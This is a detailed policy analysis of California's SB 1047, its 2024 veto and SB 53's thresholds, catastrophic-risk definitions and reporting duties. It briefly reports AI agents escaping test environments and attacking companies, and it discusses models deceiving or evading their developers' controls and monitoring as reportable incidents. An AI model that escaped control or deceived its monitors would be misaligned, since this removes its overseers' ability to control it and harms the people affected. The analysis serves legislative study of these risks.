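Some people who wanted regulation thought Wiener had given up too much. Kohler reports that they objected to the loss of criminal penalties for perjury, the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, and the limits on enforcement before harm. A commentary in Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047* criticised the limits on enforcement, comparing the amended bill to punishing an offshore oil company for negligence only after a spill. The comparison was accurate for the main penalty but left out injunctions, which the Attorney General could still have sought before any harm.

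The commentary's critics also feared that legislators would treat a weak law as sufficient and stop working on AI. A political scientist quoted in the Los Angeles Times thought the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. If so, Wiener may have needed them to get any law at all. But he gave up most of the penalties for careless testing, and among the large developers he gained only Anthropic's judgement that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

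## The Governor's veto and the argument about model size

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Of the bill's four most disputed definitions, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected only to that of a covered model. He argued that it measured "the cost and number of computations needed to develop an AI model", when the state should perhaps evaluate a system's actual risks. He did not discuss reasonable care, derivative models or the wording of critical harm, and he did not repeat opponents' complaints about kill switches, open-source models or unclear wording.

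OpenAI and several members of Congress wanted California to leave these risks to the federal government, but Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties.

Newsom may also have objected to the other three definitions, since a governor can veto a bill over one objection and has no duty to list the rest. Twelve days before the veto, he spoke publicly of a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as the law firm Covington & Burling reported. That worry has more to do with derivative models and the duty of care than with the compute threshold, and it does not appear in the veto message. The message is therefore better evidence of the case Newsom wanted to make in public than of why he vetoed the bill.

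### Small models and a false sense of security

Newsom first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security.

The veto's starting point is correct for the developer's duties. Its warning about small models is also plausible, because training compute is only loosely related to danger. A model trained only on genetic data, for example, might help someone design a pathogen even if its training took far fewer than 10^26 operations. But the fact that the threshold would miss some dangerous models is no reason to leave large models unregulated.

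Besides these two premises, the conclusion requires that people believe the law protects them from more than it does, and then take fewer precautions or stop asking for better laws. Newsom offered no evidence that they would. Every partial law carries the same risk, including some he had just signed. AB 2655, for example, requires online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, but only if they have at least a million users in California. A fake video can do damage on a smaller platform too, but Newsom did not treat that as a reason to veto the bill.

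Even if the bill had given the public a false sense of security, the obvious remedy would have been another law for small models, but the veto left both large and small models without one. The argument is stronger as a claim about politics, because a legislature that has passed one AI safety law may feel less urgency to pass another. Some people who wanted stronger regulation feared the amended bill would have this effect.

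Newsom could have made a better case for his veto by citing the $100 million cost threshold, which kept the state's regulators from extending the bill to dangerous models that were cheap to train. He wanted any framework to "keep pace with the technology itself", and this limit prevented the bill from doing so.

Newsom also objected that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a measurement-based study of how AI systems' abilities are developing. He was partly right, but nobody could have measured the danger of a model trained with 10^26 operations before one existed. The bill would have required developers to test such models, record the results and show their protocols to the state, which would have produced much of the evidence he wanted.

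### Whether a large model's "basic functions" need rules

Newsom also argued that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wrote that it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performs them.

Taken literally, this misdescribes the bill. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties as a developer. In a line-by-line reply to the veto message, Mowshowitz pointed out that the bill restricted only the release of unreasonably dangerous models, not functions.

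A fairer reading of the Governor's argument is that the bill would have given a developer the same duties however harmless its plans. A company that spent $139 million training a model solely to forecast the weather would have needed a safety protocol and an annual audit, which would have been a waste of effort. But a developer's plans for a general-purpose model are a poor guide to the danger, because a model that answers questions from a shop's customers may also be able to explain how to grow a pathogen.

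Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible, because if size is a bad measure of danger, a threshold based on size will miss some dangerous systems and include some harmless ones. But they suggest different replacements. Newsom's concern about small models suggests a threshold based on what a model can do, while his concern about regulating the basic functions of large models suggests one based on how a model is used.

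| System | Would SB 1047 apply to its developer? | Would a law based on use apply? | Would a law based on tested abilities apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model above both thresholds, used for customer service | Yes | No | Only if tests found dangerous abilities |
| Weather model above both thresholds | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Small model that ranks job applicants | No | Yes | No |
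| Small model that can design pathogens | No | Only if the law listed biological research | Yes |

Newsom's suggestion that the state evaluate a system's actual risks, whatever its size, best fits the last column. But someone has to decide which models to test. SB 1047 used compute and cost to select models, then required an evaluation of their risks. Without any threshold, even a startup with a $50,000 model would have to test it for catastrophic abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a worry about chilling effects.

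### What a use-based law would look like

Covington & Burling compared Newsom's wording with two anti-discrimination measures, Colorado's SB 205, which became law in May 2024, and California's AB 2930, which failed that August. Laws of this kind begin with a list of important decisions. A later California bill, AB 1018, covered areas such as employment, finance and housing, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). It would have required developers to check their tools for bias and given people rights to correct and appeal automated decisions.

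Such a law would cover a general-purpose model only for some tasks. If a bank used one model both to write advertisements and to assess loan applications, the law would cover only the loan assessments. This approach is sensible for preventing discrimination because the bank knows what it is using the model for, it makes thousands of similar decisions, and an auditor can compare the results for different groups.

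Regulating high-risk uses is much less useful against a terrorist who wants help with a nerve agent. The terrorist will not register the use, and the request may come through the same chat interface that everyone else uses. Mowshowitz argued that once a capable model is public, its developer has little control over what people do with it, and none if the weights are public too. Lawmakers could respond by forbidding developers to release models that can give such help. That rule would regulate the model rather than its use, so it would be similar to SB 1047, and lawmakers would again have to decide which developers must test their models.

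Use-based rules would, however, have covered one kind of catastrophe that SB 1047 missed. A small model that controls part of a power grid could malfunction and cause a disaster, and the grid's operator would know that the setting was dangerous. A law can also combine the two approaches, as the European Union's AI Act does with special rules for listed high-risk uses and a compute threshold for general-purpose models.

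Use-based rules would not necessarily be easier on business either. KQED reported that nearly 100 companies opposed the 2024 discrimination bill, including the drug maker Pfizer, the insurer Blue Shield of California and the dating company Bumble. Johnson reports in *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* that the bill's successor, AB 1018, had more than 70 opponents when its author postponed it for a year in September 2025, partly to allow more talks with Newsom. A rule about hiring or lending affects everyone who hires or lends, far more than the few developers affected by a rule about frontier models. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised SB 1047, was even more worried than Mowshowitz about where use-based regulation would lead. He noted that would-be state contractors already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

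### Replies to the veto

Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He argued that the veto left the most powerful AI companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers, only unenforceable voluntary commitments. He also said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

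In the same statement, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety, because catastrophic threats might emerge quickly. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice promised to keep campaigning. Teri Olle, director of the third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry" and did not address Newsom's reasoning.

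The California Chamber of Commerce was grateful for the veto. In its *Request for Veto* (2024), sent on 6 September, the Chamber and its allies had complained of unrealistic guarantees, liability regardless of culpability, intrusive checks on cloud customers and kill switches. Newsom adopted none of these objections in his veto message. After the veto, the Chamber asked for future laws with "clear and consistent definitions" that conformed to national standards, and for better enforcement against uses of AI that were already illegal. Newsom had not asked for clearer definitions. In his message he seemed to invite a law that covered small models, which would have affected many more of the Chamber's members.

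The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The bill had won the votes of 30 of the 40 senators, which was enough, but only 48 of the 80 Assembly members, six too few. The Legislature had not overridden a governor's veto since 1979.

### Other explanations

Many commentators doubted that Newsom had given his real reason. Mowshowitz looked for people who believed the explanation and found only Ball, who believed parts of it. He and the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quoted, were sure that Newsom would also have vetoed a more comprehensive bill. Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed the bill, thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although his message had criticised the bill for leaving out small models.

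Newsom's silence while the Legislature was still amending the bill supports the doubters. *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that on the same weekend he vetoed SB 1047, he also vetoed a bill on driverless trucks and wrote that its supporters had rejected several amendments he had offered. If small models had been his main concern with SB 1047, he could have offered Wiener an amendment about them.

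The most popular alternative explanation is pressure from the industry. The Los Angeles Times found that Facebook and Google had spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, and that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall, including Ron Conway, an investor who opposed SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. This shows that opponents had access to Newsom, but not that they changed his mind. The lobbying money also went toward dozens of other policies, and Newsom had signed bills that the industry fought, including limits on addictive feeds for children. The bill's supporters also had influential friends, among them Elon Musk and much of Hollywood.

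Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that opinion was so divided that his decision could depend on how persuasive his most recent caller had been. If he meant it, he had no firm objection to the bill in mid-September, and lobbying could have mattered a great deal.

Members of Congress also pressed Newsom. White and Korte (2024), in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, report that Pelosi was close to Newsom, and that many people saw her intervention as an attempt to weaken Wiener before a contest with her daughter for Pelosi's seat. That might explain why Pelosi intervened, but it is weak evidence about why Newsom vetoed the bill. He also rejected Lofgren and others' argument for waiting for Congress.

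The evidence for the state's economic interest is better because it comes from Newsom. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said on 17 September, as reported in Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He added that signing the wrong bills over several years could profoundly damage California's competitiveness. California also relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and White and Korte describe how technology booms and busts had recently swung the budget from a huge surplus to a deficit.

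SB 1047 may not have threatened that income. On the day of Newsom's remarks, the bill's chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 per cent, but Mowshowitz found no substantial movement in technology shares that day or after the veto. Investors apparently did not expect the bill to cost these companies much, though Newsom may have.

The last proposed explanation for the veto is Newsom's political ambition. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run for president. No reporting shows that Newsom made this calculation. But polls showed more support for the bill than opposition, with 62 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against in a survey whose wording Ball had helped to write. A candidate might still have worried more about angering a few donors than about displeasing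 millions of voters who had only a mild interest in the subject.

Newsom's later decisions make it hard to believe that the size threshold was decisive in his veto. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. On 18 September 2026, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he asked for recommendations on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and independent auditors inside the largest developers. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, called this a "change of tune". The order followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed. But SB 53 also cost the industry much less than SB 1047 would have, which fits the economic explanation better than the one in his veto message.

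### The expert working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help lead work on "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to the California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), they were to produce the trajectory analysis that he had found missing from the bill. He also told the state's emergency services office to extend its study of AI threats beyond energy to water systems and then communications.

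Li's appointment annoyed the bill's supporters because she had campaigned against it and had her own AI startup. Olle told Politico that it was ironic to give this work to outspoken opponents, and doubted that anything meaningful would come of it. Li replied that it would be ironic to design safeguards without the people who build AI. She argued that if leaders of startups and universities had a conflict of interest, so did the leaders of the largest technology companies, who already had the most say in policy. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025, and SB 53 drew on its recommendations.

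## Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

The working group's final report advises on how lawmakers should decide which AI developers to cover. SB 53 follows some of this advice closely and goes against other parts. It keeps SB 1047's figure of 10^26 operations but replaces the $100 million training-cost test with a company revenue test. It also drops the catch-all category of harm and sets a numerical threshold for mass casualties.

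### What the working group advised

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to build the model (including training compute), the model's performance (such as on a test of finding software flaws), or the model's impact (such as how many businesses use it). It advises legislators to choose the measure that fits their purpose. A law meant to protect startups could exempt small companies, while a law against the misuse of dangerous abilities could rely on tests of those abilities.

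The group also asked how early a developer can know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but outsiders may need to monitor the developer's computers to check the figure. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, but outsiders can then repeat the tests. The group warned that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, and cited an earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

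The group agreed with many of SB 1047's critics about compute. It added that models for different kinds of data, such as text and video, use vastly different amounts of computing. It concluded that compute thresholds, if legislators used them at all, might work best as an easy first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look.

The group was more critical of general measures of company size. It argued that small companies can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by head count. A size test could also cover a huge company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on a draft of the report, agreed that compute thresholds combined with other measures were better than thresholds based on the developer.

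The group recommended that legislators provide a way to change not only the numbers in their chosen measures but "the metrics altogether". It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the regulator consider a model's test results and number of users as well as its compute.

### Frontier models and frontier developers

The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *foundation model* as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

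A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train it. A company that plans a training run of 1.2×10^26 operations therefore becomes a frontier developer when the run begins. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it.

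SB 1047 did not require a model to be general-purpose. It would have covered a weather-forecasting model that passed its two thresholds, whereas SB 53 excludes such a model however much computing went into it. This addresses Newsom's complaint about burdening harmless systems but worsens the other problem he raised. He had warned that small, specialised models might be dangerous, and SB 53 leaves out large specialised models too. A model trained only on genetic data with 3×10^26 operations could be very good at designing pathogens, but SB 53 would not cover it because it would not be a foundation model.

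Because SB 53 drops the training-cost test, cheaper computing can also bring more developers under the law. In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations costs $35 million if chips rent for $0.50 an hour. At that price, SB 1047 would have excluded a model trained with slightly more operations, while SB 53 makes its developer a frontier developer. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expects more models to cross the compute threshold over time for similar reasons. The revenue test limits the effect, because a small company whose model crosses the compute threshold has only the lighter duties.

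Revenue is easier to establish than the market price of a training run because companies already keep accounts, but it is a poor measure of what a company can afford. A startup that has raised $2 billion and sold almost nothing is not a large frontier developer. A lab with no sales of its own counts as one if it belongs to a car maker with $50 billion in revenue. A private university that trains a frontier model also counts if it has more than $500 million in revenue.

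| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any AI model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations |
| Size of the company | No test | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties |
| Later training | Separate test for fine-tuning a covered model: 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million | Added to the original training run |
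| Modified copies | "Covered model derivatives" | No such category |
| Amount of harm | Mass casualties, with no number; $500 million for cyberattacks and crimes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss |
| Weapons | Mass casualties from making or using a weapon | Expert-level help in making or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | Critical infrastructure only; the model attacks or gives precise instructions | Any target; the model attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
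| Crimes by a model | Limited human oversight; crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | No meaningful human oversight; murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Escape from human control | Not listed separately | Listed |
| Other harms of similar severity | Included | Not included |
| Several events | Related cyberattacks count together | The harm must arise from a single incident |

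### Fine-tuning another company's model

SB 53 adds together the compute used in different stages of training, an issue SB 1047 left open. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". For example, a company that uses 8×10^25 operations on the original run and 4×10^25 on reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model.

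The count is less clear when one company trains the original model and another fine-tunes it. The definition of a frontier model adds together the computing used for both, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing "the person has used". Whether the company doing the fine-tuning is a frontier developer can depend on which wording controls.

| Original developer's computing | Fine-tuner's computing | Frontier developer if only its own computing counts? | Frontier developer if both count? |
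|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2×10^26 | 10^23 | No | Yes |
| 8×10^25 | 4×10^25 | No | Yes |
| 10^24 | 3×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Lawyers have mostly responded cautiously. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), which discusses New York's nearly identical wording, points out that later training could push a model over the threshold even if the original run did not. It advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them, but does not say whose computing they should count. JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*, tells companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute. Estimating it may be impossible for someone else's model, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing they used.

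The better reading is that only the fine-tuner's own computing counts. Otherwise a student who spent $2 fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model would become a frontier developer, even though the Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The drawback is that neither company in the middle row of the table is a frontier developer, although the finished model has had 1.2×10^26 operations of training.

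A related worry is that the original developer might have duties for versions of its model that others made. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and the commentary *More on SB 53* asks whose modifications count. The original developer may not know about a change, and with open weights the person who made it may be anonymous. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups asked the Legislature to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models substantially modified by unaffiliated parties, but the enacted text does not say this.

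The duty probably does not make the original developer responsible for a stranger's version of its model, because it applies to a frontier developer when that developer deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available to someone else. The law firm Latham & Watkins also notes that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, imposes no downstream liability on developers. But publishing weights counts as deployment, because the definition includes making a model available for modification. A large frontier developer assessing the risk of publishing its weights therefore has good reason to consider what other people might do to the model.

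### The four cases under SB 53

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as an event, while SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's creation, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the amount of harm in the table above. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model gives the listed help with a weapon, commits the listed attacks or crimes, or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss.

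Of the four cases tested earlier against SB 1047, only the fraud clearly changes outcome.

Neither text covers the household robot that stabs eight people, but the reason is definite in SB 53, which sets a threshold of 51 people. If the same fault made 500 robots attack on the same day, SB 1047 would have covered the harm. SB 53 probably covers it too, although the developer could argue that these were 500 incidents rather than one.

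SB 53 still covers the weapon recipe. It exempts information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, but dozens of scattered papers are not similar to a working plan. This is clearer than SB 1047's test of what an ordinary person could reasonably access, but it is weaker if the whole plan is in a single obscure dissertation that only a specialist would find. SB 53 would probably exempt the model's help in that case, which SB 1047 would probably have covered.

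The faulty software update was unlikely to qualify under SB 1047 and is even less likely to qualify under SB 53. The agent made an innocent mistake, which is neither a cyberattack nor one of the listed crimes. If ambulances had failed to reach patients and 60 people had died, the state would have had a reasonable case under SB 1047's catch-all. SB 53 has no category for a deadly accident, so the state would have to show that the agent evaded someone's control, for example by getting around a rule that a human must approve each update.

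The fraud probably qualified under SB 1047 because the $600 million loss was above that bill's threshold, but it is well below SB 53's $1 billion. If there were twice as many victims, the loss would be $1.2 billion, but the company could still argue that 40,000 thefts over several months are not a "single incident". The bill's July 2025 text had referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a court might infer that the Legislature shortened the phrase on purpose.

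SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in some respects. Under SB 1047, a radiological bomb that killed three people but made a financial district unusable would have qualified only through the catch-all provision. SB 53 covers it directly if a model gave expert-level help and the property damage exceeded $1 billion, because the financial threshold now applies to weapons too.

The largest loss of coverage from SB 1047 to SB 53 is for cyberattacks that people supervise. Suppose criminals use a model to plan an attack on California's power grid, approve each step themselves and do $2 billion of damage. SB 1047 would have covered this attack if the model gave precise instructions, but SB 53 does not because humans supervised it. This omission is serious because skilled criminals have good reason to supervise an expensive operation closely.

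A separate term, *critical safety incident*, determines which events a frontier developer must report. It includes four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

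Only the item on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm. SB 1047 would have counted the theft of a model's weights as an incident once the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft counts only if someone is hurt or if it contributes to a catastrophe that destroys property.

### How the definitions changed between July and September 2025

Wiener added these rules to SB 53 in early July 2025, when the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers. MultiState's policy newsletter article *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) noted that this version covered developers based on compute alone, with no dollar threshold. The table compares the law Newsom signed with the July version, as summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) for a hearing on 16 July.

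| | Text of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Company size | No revenue test | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| Models | All of a covered developer's foundation models, unless it explained why some posed no material catastrophic risk | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
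| Theft of weights | Always a critical safety incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Who could change the scope | The Attorney General, by regulation | The Legislature, after yearly recommendations |

Most of these changes narrowed the bill, but lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 widened it. The committee's summaries refer to 100 and 50 "deaths", although both versions of the text also counted serious injuries.

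The revenue test was introduced in two steps, starting in July, when the committee quoted the working group's advice to use compute only as a first filter and Wiener agreed to add a requirement of more than $100 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had recently proposed the same figure. The committee used the group's doubts about compute to justify a test of company size, which the group had also cautioned against. Combining the two tests is more defensible than using size alone, because a large company that only experiments with AI will not reach 10^26 operations. But the group had envisioned a closer look at companies that passed the compute filter, and revenue does not measure how dangerous a model is.

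In September, the revenue threshold for the full duties rose to $500 million, and the bill added a tier of lighter duties for other frontier developers. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue therefore moved from the full duties to the lighter ones. One with $50 million, which the July amendments would have exempted, gained some duties.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, explains that Wiener had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. It also prints a letter in which the Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to the revenue test. They argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size" and cited the working group's passage about DeepSeek.

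The argument is sound, but DeepSeek does not illustrate it well. Its best-known models at the time used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the compute threshold would have excluded them regardless of the company's revenue. The Chamber also already held an "oppose unless amended" position in July, when the bill had no revenue test, so the test was not the only obstacle to the Chamber's support.

Later amendments removed smaller models from the bill, a change that attracted less attention but may matter more. Under the July text, a company that had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations also had to assess its smaller models or explain why they were safe. This requirement would have partly addressed Newsom's warning about small models without burdening small companies. SB 53's definitions would not apply to a specialised biology model that a leading developer trained with 5×10^24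 operations.

### Who can update the definitions

Under the July text, the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" by regulation from 2027. MultiState described this as "a ton of power over AI model developers". But if poorly funded developers, or those well behind the frontier, turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could only have proposed a solution to the Legislature.

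The September amendments removed the power. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, the California Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer. Its recommendations change nothing unless the Legislature passes another law, though Orrick describes SB 53 as "designed to evolve". SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute figure.

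When the department makes its recommendations, it must consider federal and international thresholds and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government. The statute also sets three aims for the definitions, which closely follow the working group's practical questions:

- a company should be able to tell as early as possible, before training or deploying a model, whether the law will cover it;
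- the test should be as simple as possible;
- someone other than the developer should be able to verify the result.

The current definitions meet the first two aims fairly well. A developer can estimate its compute in advance, and it knows last year's revenue. But a company that starts training in November 2027 and releases the model in March 2028 may not know at the start which duties will apply at release, because they depend on its full 2027 revenue.

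SB 53's revenue and compute thresholds can be hard to verify. Listed companies publish their revenue, but private ones often don't, and no developer has to publish its training compute. The law also omits SB 1047's record-keeping rule for operators of large computing clusters, which would have given the state another source of evidence.

The aims would also make it difficult to adopt a threshold based on a system's actual risks, which Newsom seemed to want in 2024. Outsiders can repeat a test of a model's abilities, but the developer learns the result only after training, and experts may disagree about which test to use. The committee expected the department to be free to recommend criteria based on capabilities, but the department would then have to accept a later and more complicated determination.

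Another difficulty is that the department must aim for a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models at the frontier of AI development, which may leave out some dangerous models. If the leading models of 2030 take 10^28 operations to train, the department might recommend a higher threshold, even if a model trained with 2×10^26 operations could still help someone make a biological weapon. The Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation.

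### The same definitions in New York

New York has adopted nearly the same definitions in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Newsom did not raise this objection in his message vetoing SB 1047.

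The original RAISE Act resembled SB 1047 more closely. As Cooley explains, it covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million to train, and defined large developers by what they spent on computing. It also covered models made by distilling a frontier model. The amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed the cost test and the rule on distillation. They also replaced "critical harm", which had required either at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, with California's "catastrophic risk".

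The codified text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, now repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including their weaknesses. Both laws exclude a distilled model trained with 10^24 operations, even if it has inherited dangerous abilities from a much larger one. Both also leave unclear whose computing counts when one company fine-tunes another's model, so a court decision in either state could influence the other.

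The remaining differences concern where and to whom the definitions apply, and how they may be updated. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amendments, limits the act to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Unlike California's law, it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. From 2028, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must report every year and recommend any updates to the act, but the provision omits California's three aims for future definitions.

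## What SB 53 requires and how it has worked since January 2026

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets each large developer decide how much testing is enough, as long as the developer publishes its plan, follows it and tells the truth about it. A company that tested a dangerous model for two weeks might have violated SB 1047 because a careful company would have taken six. It would violate SB 53 only if its own plan promised six weeks or if it misled people about what it had done.

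### What developers must publish and report

The plan, called the frontier AI framework, must cover ten subjects, according to the enacted text as AGORA reproduces it. They include the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A company could probably cover the item on outside assessors by writing that it had no plans to hire any.

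| Duty | Large frontier developers | Other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Yes | No |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Basic facts only, such as the release date, languages and intended uses |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
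| Send the state summaries of any risk assessments on internal use | Yes, normally every three months | No |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | About catastrophic risk |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty for breaking the publication and reporting rules | $1 million per violation | None in SB 53 |

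A developer can include its transparency report in a system card, the document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model. Developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only the developers' reports.

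Developers must provide summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The summaries are required because, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained, the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but Wiener made them confidential in September 2025.

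Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page now offers a confidential channel for incident reports and summaries, neither of which is open to public records requests. The state's first anonymised report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, so the public does not yet know how many developers have reported.

The special whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who discovers a false safety statement has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Wiener removed contractors from the rules in September 2025, so they do not protect outside testers or auditors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these late changes for narrowing eligibility.

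The rules are fairly strong for the employees they do protect. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The rules also cover warnings about any of the company's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### What a violation costs

Only the Attorney General can seek the $1 million penalty, and only from a large frontier developer. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident violates SB 53 but faces no penalty under it. The state might still sue that developer under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices.

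For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales. If the company skipped a $5 million testing programme promised in its framework, it might pay $1 million for breaking the framework and another $1 million for falsely claiming to have followed it. It would then save $3 million even if the state were certain to catch it. The penalties could be higher if a court counted each model or each day as a separate violation, a question the law's text leaves open.

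The Assembly committee called these penalties much more lenient than SB 1047's, which is true after a disaster. SB 1047's penalty for a first violation could then have reached $13.9 million for a training run that cost $139 million. But SB 53 lets the state fine a company for skipping its tests even if there has been no harm or imminent threat, which SB 1047's main penalty did not allow.

SB 53 is close to the first half of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, which would have limited enforcement before any harm occurred mainly to developers that broke their own protocols or lied about them. It omits the second half, liability after a catastrophe, so victims must rely on ordinary negligence law.

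### What Wiener gave up and whom it satisfied

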